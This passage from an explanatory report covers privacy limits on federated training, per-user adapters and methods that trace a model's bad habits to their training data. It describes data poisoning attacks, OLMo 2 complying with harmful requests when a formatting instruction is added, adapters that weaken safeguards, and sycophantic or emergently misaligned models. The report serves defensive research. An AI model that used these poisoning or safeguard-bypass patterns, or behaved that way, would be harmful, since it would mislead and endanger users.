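Someone who typed the same misspelling ten thousand times can therefore contribute an update no larger than *C* in that round. The server sums the clipped updates, adds random noise with standard deviation *z* × *C*, divides by the number of phones and applies the result to the shared model. Training takes several hundred to several thousand rounds, and a timer on each phone stops the phone from taking part again for a few days.

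Google set *z* to 7, so in a single round the noise in any one direction is typically seven times as large as the most one phone can contribute. But if all 6,500 phones contribute the maximum in the same direction, their total is more than 900 times the noise. The noise therefore mostly hides one person's quirks without hiding patterns that many people share.

### The guarantee as a limit on contamination

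Clipping and noise together provide differential privacy. The guarantee is user-level if it covers everything one person contributed, and example-level if it covers only a single message or passage. Let *D* be many people's data, *D*′ the same data without one person's, and *M* the training procedure. Training has user-level (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of outcomes *O*:

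P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *O*] + δ

The same must hold with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. A smaller ε is a stricter limit, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. Google sets δ at 10⁻¹⁰. The probabilities come from the randomness of training, including the added noise.

An outcome can be anything that someone could test in the finished model, such as a wrong answer to a particular question. The definition therefore makes the same comparison as the one between the memory states *S* and *S*⁺ in the patient example. Suppose that training without one person's data would produce the wrong answer 1 percent of the time. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, adding that person's data can raise this to at most:

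0.01 × e¹ ≈ 0.027

This ceiling of 2.7 percent holds however many messages or ratings the person sends. The rating attack by Hilel and colleagues raised a model's acceptance of an invented animal from 5 to 51 percent. If all the poisoned ratings had come from one account, the ceiling on acceptance would have been about 14 percent.

The limit weakens quickly when people act together, because the factor for *k* people is e^(*k*ε). Three people could raise the 1 percent to as much as 20 percent. For five, the factor is about 148, which gives a meaningless ceiling of 148 percent. Applying the inequality to the opposite outcome lowers the ceiling to 99.3 percent, which is hardly more useful. The limit offers practically no protection against an attacker with twenty accounts, so a service would still need to restrict how many accounts one person can have.

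Contamination between operators raises a similar problem. If a furniture shop has fifty employees who all teach the model its tax rule, a guarantee for each employee barely limits the shop's influence. The developer would have to clip everything from one customer as a single contribution. With 200 customers instead of 6,500 phones, and *z* still at 7, even a lesson that all of them taught would be at most 29 times the noise. These guarantees would not have prevented the goblins, which came from OpenAI's own reward, or the flattery that many ChatGPT users liked.

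A guarantee designed for privacy also depends on assumptions that an attacker can break. Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds for "well-behaved clients", and in their system each phone clips its own update. This protects honest owners, but someone with a modified phone could skip the clipping and send a much larger update. Some of Google's models also used secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so the server could not have inspected that update separately.

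### The limits and accuracy that Google reported

Google often reports a related measure, zero-concentrated differential privacy, whose parameter ρ is likewise smaller for a stricter limit. It takes account of how likely effects of different sizes are, so it gives a closer ceiling than ε for many outcomes. If an outcome has probability *p* without a person's data, its probability with them is at most the following, provided ρ is less than ln(1/*p*):

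exp[−(√ln(1/*p*) − √ρ)²]

Xu and colleagues compared several private models with the earlier neural models they replaced, which had no such guarantee. The last column applies the formula to an outcome with a probability of 1 percent:

| Model | Change in suggestions picked (%) | Change in accuracy (%) | ρ | Ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US English | −0.39 | +0.11 | 1.31 | 37 |
| US English, secure aggregation | −0.30 | +0.15 | 0.25 | 7 |
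| Brazilian Portuguese | +0.18 | +0.29 | 0.45 | 11 |
| Indian English | +0.19 | +0.40 | 1.14 | 31 |

The private models seem to lose almost no accuracy. However, they had first trained on public web text, which may have offset some of the harm from the noise. Five European models gained much more accuracy, between 7.7 and 12.5 percent, but they replaced simple word-count models, so their gains are weak evidence of how privacy affects accuracy.

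Smaller populations had weaker limits. Google estimated that 16.6 million phones were available for Brazilian Portuguese, and no phone took part more than three times in 3,600 rounds. For European Portuguese it estimated about 830,000 phones, and each could take part up to eight times in 530 rounds. European Portuguese therefore had a ρ of 1.86 and a ceiling of 54 percent, compared with a ceiling of 11 percent for Brazilian Portuguese.

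By February 2024, Google had released more than 30 such models. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) gives the models' ε values as 0.994 to 13.69, and describes 1 as a strong guarantee and 10 as a reasonable one. At 13.69, the factor e^ε is nearly 900,000, so a value that is acceptable for privacy can give a very weak guarantee against contamination, although one person's actual effect may be much smaller than the worst case. To reach 0.994 for Brazilian Portuguese, Google used more than 12,000 phones per round and let each take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds.

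*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that all Gboard production models trained on user data had guarantees of this kind by July 2025. Google trained the keyboard's larger proofreading model on synthetic text instead, and used small private models to estimate which examples best resembled real typing.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, which Google Research announced on 2 October 2026. Phones now upload encrypted training data, and all training runs on servers. Only programs listed in a public log can obtain the decryption keys, and these programs run in protected hardware that hides the data from the people operating the training. Outsiders can inspect the programs to check how they enforce the guarantee.

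Because the server has the uploads before training begins, it can space out each phone's contributions. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, this lowered the maximum number of times any phone took part from eight to three, and about half as much noise was enough for the same guarantee. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, the best new model had a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model in use. Typing speed and the rate at which people changed words stayed about the same.

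By the formula above, this lowers the ceiling for a 1 percent outcome from 16 to 6 percent. The ceiling is 23 percent for two phones acting together, and for five there is again no useful limit. The new design should also stop a modified phone from skipping the clipping, because the server now does it. The phone's owner could still upload false text. The largest model Google has trained this way has 10 million weights, while the model in the rating attack had about seven billion.

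### What two checkpoints can reveal

The same limit reduces a disclosure risk that comes with frequent updates. When a developer releases a new checkpoint, anyone who recorded the old one's behaviour can compare the two, and much of the difference comes from the data in between. For a phrase *s*, the comparison could be:

log [*p*_new(*s*) / *p*_old(*s*)]

Suppose a sentence about a company's unannounced merger had a probability of one in a billion before the update and one in a hundred thousand afterwards. Its score would be about 9.2. A well-known proverb might be far more probable, but its score would be close to zero because both checkpoints had learned it. A competitor with only the new checkpoint would find it much harder to tell which unusual phrases were recent.

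Two studies in 2020 showed that comparing a model's outputs before and after an update can reveal information about the data used to update it. In *Updates-Leak*, Salem and colleagues inferred the labels of images newly added to the training data of image classifiers and reconstructed some of the images. In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues recovered detailed information about changes in language models' training data. Those models were much smaller than current assistants, and many services now return only text, which gives an outsider less to compare than exact probabilities. It is therefore uncertain how much the same comparison would reveal about a commercial assistant today.

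The risk is greater when few people contributed to an update, as might happen with a product that releases a checkpoint every five hours. Differential privacy limits this risk only if the guarantee covers all the released versions together. In the simplest accounting, the ε values of the updates add up for anyone whose data went into all of them. Five updates with an ε of 1 therefore allow a factor of 148, just as five people do in one update. A programmer who contributed to all 34 checkpoints that Cursor could release in a week would have a total ε of 34, which is practically no guarantee.

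Even restarting a failed training run can reveal data. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that publishes a checkpoint every ten rounds and fails during round 206. Their system lets the program resume from the states saved after rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one. Resuming from an earlier state would publish a second version of the round 200 checkpoint with different noise, and someone could learn more from the two versions together than from either alone.

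### Rare but correct lessons

Limiting each person's influence also limits people who are right. If a pharmacist is the only user to correct the dose of a rare medicine, clipping and noise affect that correction the same way they would affect an attacker's false claim. With Gboard's settings, seven phones would have to send updates of the maximum allowed size in the same direction in one round to equal the typical noise. Gboard's results do not show how much this matters, because average typing speed would hardly change if the model failed to learn a rare word.

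Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested the learning of new facts directly. They used GPT-J, a model with six billion weights whose original training data contained nothing from after 2020. They fine-tuned it on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, which included 124 on AI and 231 on science that were all newer than its original data. The model then wrote articles from the titles alone, and a program split these into separate claims and checked them against the originals. These are the average percentages of claims that passed:

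| Training | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| None on these articles | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Without differential privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

On the AI articles, ordinary training gained 4.8 points, training with an ε of 16 gained 0.9, and training with an ε of 8 gained nothing. The models did better on science, probably because their original training had already covered many of the concepts. The differences between private and ordinary training were statistically significant except for the AI articles at an ε of 16. Human raters found the same pattern in a small sample, judging 51 percent of claims in the better AI articles correct after ordinary training and 43 percent at an ε of 16.

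When these models failed to learn a fact, they often wrote something false in its place. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more possible next words, which makes wrong ones more likely. When they varied how often a fact appeared in the training data, it had to appear several times before a private model learned it at all. Under stricter limits, the model did not learn it even at the highest frequencies they tested.

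Results on other measures are more favourable. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that language models fine-tuned with adapters can keep competitive accuracy at an ε of up to 8, but that accuracy drops sharply under stricter limits. The two results are compatible, because a model can keep its general accuracy while failing to learn rare facts. In the experiments by Ramesh and colleagues, the private models often predicted the text of the articles better on average than the ordinary model, but wrote fewer true claims about the same topics.

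Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what GPT-J already knew. Its main drawback is therefore that the model learns new material less well, and learning new material is the purpose of continual learning. This drawback could be greater for a service that protects whole users, because the experiment protected only passages of 512 tokens. If one person supplied ten passages, an ε of 8 for each would add up to as much as 80 for that person, and a stricter limit would require more noise or many more contributors.

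### A separate adapter for each user

A developer could leave the shared weights unchanged and give each user or customer a separate adapter. The pharmacist's correction would then have its full effect, but only in the pharmacist's own conversations. An attacker's false claim would likewise stay in the attacker's own adapters, however many fake accounts they created. This isolation requires no added noise.

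Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) describes a comparable plan for stored memory, in which Google would keep each user's context in a separate encrypted database and the keys only on that user's devices.

Storage grows with the number of users. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) puts a typical adapter at about 1 percent of the model's size, and gives an example in which 500 adapters of 2 gigabytes each take up a terabyte. Personal adapters can be much smaller. One configuration in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* has 4.19 million weights per user. At two bytes per weight, that is about 8.4 megabytes per user, or 8.4 terabytes for a million users.

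Separate adapters can also slow down responses. Servers save time by processing many requests in one operation, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that this works for the main weights but not for adapters that differ from user to user. The delay depends partly on the software. *Scute* (2026) tested VeRA adapters, which share some weights across customers. Standard software gave each customer a separate copy of the shared weights, and its time per token rose from 36.7 milliseconds with one customer to 65.1 with sixteen. With software that read the shared weights only once per step, the time was 35.4 milliseconds with one customer and 36.1 with sixteen.

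The larger drawback of private adapters may be the loss of shared learning, since each adapter has to learn from one person's history what thousands of other users' adapters have already learned. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* measured how much users' adapters have in common. It found that 32 directions of change taken from one group of users' adapters, less than 1 percent of those available, accounted for 54 to 68 percent of the changes in other users' adapters. Random directions accounted for less than 1 percent. The paper's own method keeps the common part in shared weights and needs only eight numbers per user. It outperformed private adapters on all twelve measures, though these results come from the method's developers.

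Users can still affect one another through the part of the model they share, so that part still needs clipping, noise or some other limit. An adapter shared across a company has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because one employee's definition of "last year" can change a colleague's answer.

A private adapter also does not protect its own user from what it learns. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* that an adapter that keeps learning during a conversation can weaken the model's safeguards in the same session.

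## Tracing a behaviour in a trained model to the data that caused it

Clipping and noise limit each person's influence during training, before anyone knows what the model will learn. If the finished model misbehaves, its developer has to trace the behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* for OLMo 2, a model whose developer, the research institute Ai2, also publishes the model's training data and intermediate checkpoints.

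### A harmful habit that nobody planted

Ai2 trained OLMo 2 first on example answers and then, using DPO, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The finished model nearly always refused a harmful request that came alone, but sometimes complied if the request ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 answers to each of 120 such requests from real conversations. The version with seven billion weights gave harmful answers 7.6 percent of the time, but had almost never done so before DPO. The version with 32 billion weights gave harmful answers about 25 percent of the time. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and a human annotator agreed with it on 90.6 percent of a sample of 500.

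Safety tests would miss this habit because they usually send harmful requests without the word limits that many ordinary users add. The habit came from the 378,341 preference pairs. Twenty language models wrote the answers, and GPT-4o graded them to choose the preferred ones. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. No user's input was involved, but the twenty models were in a similar position to customers whose logs a developer pools for training.

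### Estimating influence from gradients

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect is to retrain the model without it. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) describes this as exact but says it requires too much computation for large models, and for OLMo 2 it would take 378,341 training runs. Attribution methods therefore estimate the effect, and older ones use gradients to do so. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights against the gradient to reduce the loss. If a training example and an unwanted answer have similar gradients, a training step that makes the example more likely also makes the answer more likely.

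Let *g*(*z*) be the gradient of the loss on a training example *z*, and *b* the gradient of the loss on an unwanted answer. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017, score the example as:

*b*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

*H* is the Hessian, a table of how fast each gradient changes as the weights move. If the rest of the data strongly constrains a weight, one example can hardly move it, and *H*⁻¹ reduces that weight's contribution to the score. The full table is too large to compute for a language model, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC. The theory also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which is rarely true of large models.

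TracIn leaves out the Hessian and adds up the similarity of the two gradients at several checkpoints *t*, weighted by the size of the training steps, η:

Σₜ ηₜ *b*ₜ · *g*ₜ(*z*)

LESS adapts this to the fine-tuning of language models. It adjusts each training gradient in the way the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) would, written *g*̃, and compares only directions:

Σₜ ηₜ cos(*b*ₜ, *g*̃ₜ(*z*))

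The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. It ignores the gradients' sizes, which stops short answers from dominating because they tend to have large gradients. To save computing time, LESS trains a small adapter, uses only the adapter's gradients, and compresses them with a random projection. For OLMo 2, Xiao and Aranguri trained the adapter on 5 percent of the pairs and compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers. Another method, TRAK, uses random projection to reduce the computation needed for scores similar to those from influence functions.

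The three approaches can disagree even in a model with two weights. Suppose the unwanted answer has the gradient (1, 1), and the rest of the data holds the first weight four times as firmly as the second, so that *H*⁻¹ multiplies the first number by 0.25 and the second by 1. For two training examples at a single checkpoint, leaving out the step size and the optimiser's adjustment, the scores are:

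| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (4, 0) |
| Influence function | 1.25 | 1 |
| TracIn | 2 | 4 |
| LESS | 1 | 0.71 |

TracIn ranks B first because B's gradient is large. The influence function ranks A first because B affects only the weight that is hard to change. LESS also ranks A first, because A's gradient points in exactly the right direction. No formula determines which ranking is correct for a real model, so finding out requires retraining it.

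### Comparing activations

Xiao and Aranguri's method uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, in place of gradients. It relies on the observation that many behaviours correspond to a direction in these numbers. Let *ā*(*p*, *r*) be the average activation at one layer of the model over the words of answer *r* to prompt *p*. If the model answered *r*₀ before preference tuning and *r*₁ afterwards, the vector of the behaviour change is:

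*v*_behaviour = *ā*(*p*, *r*₁) − *ā*(*p*, *r*₀)

Each training pair *d* has a prompt *p*_d, a preferred answer *r*⁺ and a rejected answer *r*⁻. Its vector is:

*v*_d = *ā*(*p*_d, *r*⁺) − *ā*(*p*_d, *r*⁻)

The pair's score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. A high score means the pair's preferred answer differs from its rejected one in the same way the model's new answer differs from its old one. All activations come from the checkpoint before preference tuning, so the method needs no gradients.

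To find a direction specific to this habit, the researchers had another model write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept the 150 that drew a harmful answer only from the tuned model and only with a formatting instruction. They then averaged the behaviour vectors for these requests. Adding this average to the earlier checkpoint's activations raised its rate of harmful answers from 0 to 29 percent when the instruction was present, and had little effect otherwise. The vector therefore represents this habit rather than harmfulness in general.

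Comparing many behaviour changes with many training pairs can also reveal behaviours that nobody has thought to test for. Xiao and Aranguri made a grid of the cosine similarities between random user prompts and random training pairs, then used a clustering program to group rows and columns with similar patterns. One cluster linked the model's increased use of bold type to pairs whose preferred answers used it. In a separate count, the model used about 6.1 bold markers per answer after preference tuning, compared with 1.1 before. Another cluster contained longer replies to greetings, and a third contained harmful requests that the model had begun to accept. The same clusters appeared in fresh random samples, but a person still had to work out what each one meant.

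The paper presents the formatting habit as something this clustering discovered. Goodfire, where Aranguri is a researcher, gives a more cautious account of the same work in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. It says that the researchers first discovered the habit through the distinctive format of some prompts in the conversation logs, and does not claim that clustering alone would have found it again. Later work gives better evidence that such searches can find behaviours people did not expect. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* introduced a way to predict from preference data, before training, what a model will learn. Ai2 (2026) reports that applying this method to the newer Olmo 3 revealed that training made the model more willing to write one oddly specific kind of fan fiction.

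### Testing the rankings by retraining

To test the rankings, Xiao and Aranguri changed the highest-scoring pairs and repeated the preference tuning from the same starting checkpoint. They either removed the pairs or switched their labels, so that the rejected answer became the preferred one. For comparison, they ranked the pairs with LESS, with GPT-5-mini's ratings of how toxic each answer was, and at random. These are the percentages of harmful answers after retraining, compared with 7.63 percent for the unchanged data:

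| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Model as judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Activations | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs selected by the activation ranking, about 8 percent of the data, reduced harmful answers by 63 percent, and switching them reduced harmful answers by 78 percent. Removing 30,000 random pairs had little effect, which is good evidence that the selected pairs, as a set, helped cause the habit. Many of the individual pairs may still have had no effect.

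Some of the 78 percent reduction from switching does not depend on choosing the right pairs, because switching 30,000 random pairs reduced harmful answers by 35 percent. Results also vary from one training run to another. The three random removals ended between 6.67 and 8.18 percent, and the published margins of error cover only differences between test prompts. The small gap between LESS and activations at 12,000 removals therefore means little.

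The best ranking depends on how much data the developer is willing to remove. With only 3,000 removals, LESS and the judge each halved the rate, while the activation ranking reduced it by a third. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients capture local effects that become unreliable further down the list, whereas activations capture similarity of meaning, which remains more reliable.

Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with activations, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. These figures exclude preparation. To find the 150 requests, the researchers generated 3.2 million answers: 100 to each of the 8,000 requests from each of two checkpoints, both with and without a formatting instruction. LESS used the same 150 requests, but the judge needed only a short instruction. The activation method is therefore cheapest for a developer who already has clear examples of the unwanted behaviour, or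 who wants to search a very large dataset. Testing any ranking also requires another round of preference tuning.

### From training pairs to their suppliers

The OLMo 2 dataset records which model wrote each answer, so Xiao and Aranguri could also look for bad sources. For each of the twenty models, they calculated the share of its preferred answers that were among the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs, and they removed the four models with the largest shares. The best ranking came from a variant that compares each pair with the 150 behaviour vectors separately. With that ranking, the rate of harmful answers fell by 85 percent, to 1.17 percent, and the score on a maths test did not fall.

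This repair removed far more data than the others. The four models had written 92,622 of the preferred answers, about 24.5 percent. Goodfire says that the researchers dropped a pair if either of its answers came from one of the four, but does not say how many pairs they dropped. If rejected answers came equally often from each of the twenty models, the repair would have removed about 40 percent of the pairs, or 150,000. The researchers did not run a comparison that removed four randomly chosen models instead, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing these four.

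The four models were not especially bad, either. They had written about 38 percent of the preferred answers in the top 3,000, roughly one and a half times their share of all preferred answers. Even the worst of them had more than 98 percent of its preferred answers outside the top 3,000. The judge's ranking led to four other models, which had written only 8.5 percent of the preferred answers, and removing those reduced harmful answers by 60 percent.

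The test still shows the value of a source label, which is easy to store when the data arrive and made the most effective repair possible. A developer that trains on customers' conversations could add up scores by customer in the same way. The customer with the highest total may not have the highest average. Suppose a furniture shop supplies 50,000 examples with an average influence of 0.02, and another account supplies 200 with an average of 0.5. The shop's total is 1,000 and the account's is 100. Removing the shop's data would probably change the model more, but the account looks more like an attacker. Totals make sense for influence functions, which estimate the size of an effect. Cosine similarities ignore size, so with those it is better to calculate the fraction of each customer's examples that rank near the top.

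Researchers already add up scores this way for public datasets. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that combined influence estimates by kind of document to find where a model's social reasoning came from. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scored datasets for sycophancy. One summarisation dataset had the highest average, 0.092, with 16.1 percent of its examples in the extreme upper tail. OpenHermes had a lower average, 0.068, but 24.2 percent of its examples were in that tail. An average can therefore hide a concentrated group of strong examples, such as those from one dishonest user among a customer's staff.

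Scores can also be grouped by deployment layer if each example is stored with its operator's system prompt and the name of the reward applied to it. If nearly all the highest-scoring examples share one system prompt, the operator's instructions are the likely source. If they come from every operator but share one reward, the developer should examine that reward, as OpenAI did when it traced the goblins.

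These methods depend on what the developer has kept. Without the text of the examples, the developer cannot score them, and if the text lacks a customer label, the scores can identify the examples but not who supplied them. The activation method also needs the checkpoint from before the training, and TracIn and LESS need several checkpoints saved during it. Keeping customers' conversations for this purpose conflicts with requests to delete them. Gboard's original system avoided collecting typed text, so nobody could trace a bad suggestion this way. Outsiders cannot use these methods on most commercial models either. According to Ai2, the work on Olmo 3 was possible because the preference pairs, checkpoints and training recipes were all public.

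### Concepts and bad advice

Two other studies in 2026 tested attribution on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad material, such as insecure code, begins to misbehave generally. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, point out that an influence function starts from one particular answer and so tends to find examples with similar wording. They replace that answer with a concept, such as evil or sycophancy, represented by a direction *v* in the activations *a*. The score becomes:

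∇(*v* · *a*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

Here ∇(*v* · *a*) is the gradient of how strongly the concept is active. Without the Hessian and the terms that link activations to weights, the formula compares *v* with the change in activations that the example requires, which is roughly the activation for the example's answer minus the activation for the model's own answer. Leaving out the model's own answer too gives the quickest version, *v* · *a*(*z*). Xiao and Aranguri's score is similar to the version with the subtraction, but uses the rejected answer from the training pair instead of the model's own answer, so this derivation helps explain why comparing activations can work.

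Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with concept influence and 57 seconds with the quickest version. To compare accuracy, Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on datasets that were half harmful, then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. Concept influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The quickest version often did almost as well, but sometimes failed completely when the training material had little obvious connection to the behaviour, as with wrong maths solutions that made a model more "evil".

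They also tried it on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations. Training on all of it raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 percent that the quick version ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The harm was slight to begin with, but the result suggests that filtering doesn't have to reduce what a model learns.

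In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested whether some bad examples do more damage than others. They trained OLMo 3 on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which 45 percent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the advice made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth reduced the misalignment rate to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. Each result came from twelve training runs, so chance is a less likely explanation than in the OLMo 2 study. A program that detects harmful text could not separate the more influential examples from the less influential ones, because it correctly judged them all harmful.

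The fall from 45 to 40 percent is disappointing for a developer hoping to repair a model. The examples were largely interchangeable, and a random 5 percent of them taught the model to misbehave about as much as the full set. When many customers have taught a model the same thing, a developer can correctly rank the strongest contributors and still not find a small group whose removal would solve the problem.

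The scores also depended on the model. Examples' scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations between 0.75 and 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was usually 0.3 to 0.6 for bad car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. A developer that has deleted the relevant checkpoint therefore cannot rely on scores from another model.

### Behaviours that filtering does not remove

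The strongest evidence against tracing comes from Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They first trained a model on 6,000 conversations with risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary ones, and it misbehaved in 18.7 percent of its answers. Removing the 6,000 highest-ranked conversations reduced this to 12.2 percent with EK-FAC, 6.1 percent with an activation method and 0 percent with a language model as judge. Removing 6,000 at random reduced it to 13.9 percent. The judge did well because risky financial advice is easy to recognise. In OLMo 2, where the cause was less obvious, the judge came second to the activation method once the researchers removed 30,000 pairs.

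They then studied seven ordinary habits of OLMo 3, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of these, removing the 10 or 25 percent of training examples with the highest scores reduced the habit no more than removing random ones. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10 percent of the data did not make the phrase less common. Deleting every bold marker from the data did not make bold answers less common either. Filtering clearly reduced only one habit, refusing harmful requests, and putting the removed examples back restored it.

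Training on programming problems alone also produced most of the habits. Rosser and Lee's best guess is that the model had already acquired an assistant's character in earlier training, and that almost any assistant-style data then brings it out. If so, the data that taught the habits came from an earlier stage than the one searched. They trained a small adapter on 1 percent of the usual data, so a full training run might behave differently. Even so, a failed search has at least two possible explanations: the cause may lie in other data, or it may be spread thinly over all of the data. Data that looks entirely harmless can also cause a behaviour.

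Xiao and Aranguri's success should be read with this in mind. They used retraining to test one behaviour, a change in refusals, in one family of models, and Rosser and Lee found refusals easiest to filter. Xiao and Aranguri also searched for unknown behaviours in OLMo 3 and found that preference tuning had raised the rate of harmful answers to certain roleplay requests from 39.3 to 70.0 percent, but they did not retrain that model to confirm the cause.

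### Reinforcement learning

Xiao and Aranguri did not test their method on reinforcement learning, which Cursor uses on its customers' sessions. Tracing is harder in reinforcement learning because the model writes the answers it is trained on. If a developer removes an early answer and retrains, the model changes slightly and writes different answers from then on, so there is no fixed dataset for repeating the training.

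Some researchers use attribution during training to choose which of a model's answers it learns from. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) introduces I-PPO, which estimates the influence of the model's recent answers and filters them before the model trains on them. I-PPO is designed to improve training, so it does not show that anyone could later trace a finished model's habit to particular answers.

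Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested this kind of tracing on a habit whose cause he knew. He taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to respond to one nonsense word with another, first with ten examples and then with reinforcement learning. For the first 200 of 1,000 steps, about half the answers could earn a bonus if they contained the second word. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without the rewarded answers had made the habit less common by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random answers had no effect, so the rewarded answers did strengthen the habit.

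The attribution methods mostly found the training steps in which the model was learning something, whether or not it was the habit. They identified rewarded answers at 4.1 to 4.9 times the rate expected by chance, but ranking the steps by the size of their gradients, with no information about the habit, achieved 4.2 to 4.5 times. Gradient size worked this well because the training method learns from differences in reward between several answers to the same prompt, and the bonus created such differences.

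The results for individual answers were unstable. Random guessing would rank an answer with the habit above one without it 50 percent of the time. After Nautiyal corrected for the answers' fluency, the main method scored 49, 62 and 63 percent in three training runs with the same settings. When he sampled new answers from the second run's checkpoint, its score fell from 62 to 53 percent. The gradient of the nonsense word gave a more consistent signal, which suggests scoring individual words instead of whole answers. This is one researcher's work on a small model, but it shows that a single impressive result is weak evidence in reinforcement learning. A service like Cursor's may find it easier to identify the rule that rewarded a habit than the session the model learned it from.

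### Three ways to repair a model

Once a developer has a likely source, it can remove the data and retrain, return to an earlier checkpoint, or retrain only the affected part of a model that it built in separable parts. Xiao and Aranguri's results allow a comparison of the first two for OLMo 2. All figures are percentages, and a lower figure is better in the first and last columns:

| Model | Harmful answers | Maths | Following instructions | Refusals of safe requests |
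|---|---|---|---|---|
| After preference tuning | 7.6 | 72.5 | 70.9 | 6.8 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Near 0 | 53.8 | 65.2 | 14.4 |
| 30,000 pairs removed | 2.9 | 72.9 | 71.7 | 9.2 |
| 30,000 labels switched | 1.7 | 68.2 | 73.7 | 11.2 |

Returning to the earlier checkpoint would have removed the habit almost completely, but it would also have lowered the maths score by nearly 19 points. Removing pairs kept the improvement in maths but left more than a third of the harmful answers. Switching labels left fewer harmful answers but lowered the maths score by about 4 points, as did switching random labels.

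Restoring an earlier checkpoint is the quickest repair because it requires no training and no knowledge of the cause, which is why OpenAI could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o within about a day. This works best when someone notices the problem quickly. If Cursor discovered a flaw after three months and 400 checkpoints, going back would discard three months of learning.

An investigator can also use stored checkpoints to help find the cause, by testing the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 400 checkpoints, nine tests are enough to find the update in which a behaviour first appeared, and only that update's five hours of logs then need scoring. This works when a behaviour appears suddenly and stays. OLMo 2's habit grew gradually during training, and in such a case the search would find only the point at which the behaviour crossed a chosen threshold.

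Bourtoule and colleagues proposed the third approach, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by a vote. The developer adds each shard's data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each slice. To remove a customer whose data are all in the eighth slice of one shard, the developer returns that shard's model to the checkpoint saved before that slice and retrains it from there without the customer's data. With twenty equal shards, the other nineteen models need no change. The developer ends up with the same kind of model they would have had if the customer had never contributed, so nobody has to estimate how the customer's data affected it.

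Shards also make tracing easier. If the claim that a price excludes tax appears in only one of the twenty models' answers, its source is probably in that model's shard. Voting also limits the damage one customer can do, since a customer confined to one shard affects only one vote in twenty. But if only one pharmacist corrects the dose of a rare medicine, that correction would be outvoted too. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, and running twenty large models for every answer would be very expensive. A developer could reduce that cost by training a separate adapter for each shard on top of one fixed model.

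The developer has to divide the training data according to where problems are likely to come from. If a customer's examples are scattered across all twenty shards, removing them means retraining every model. The developer must therefore record who supplied each example before training begins, and keep each customer's examples in a single shard.

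## When the data that carry a behaviour look harmless

OpenAI could look for the source of the goblin behaviour by searching its training data for the word "goblin". Other behaviours pass from one model to another through data that never mention them, so neither a word search nor a careful reading would find the cause. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in July 2025. In February 2026, a poisoning method called Phantom Transfer produced a similar effect between unrelated models, and nearly every filter tried against it failed.

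### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

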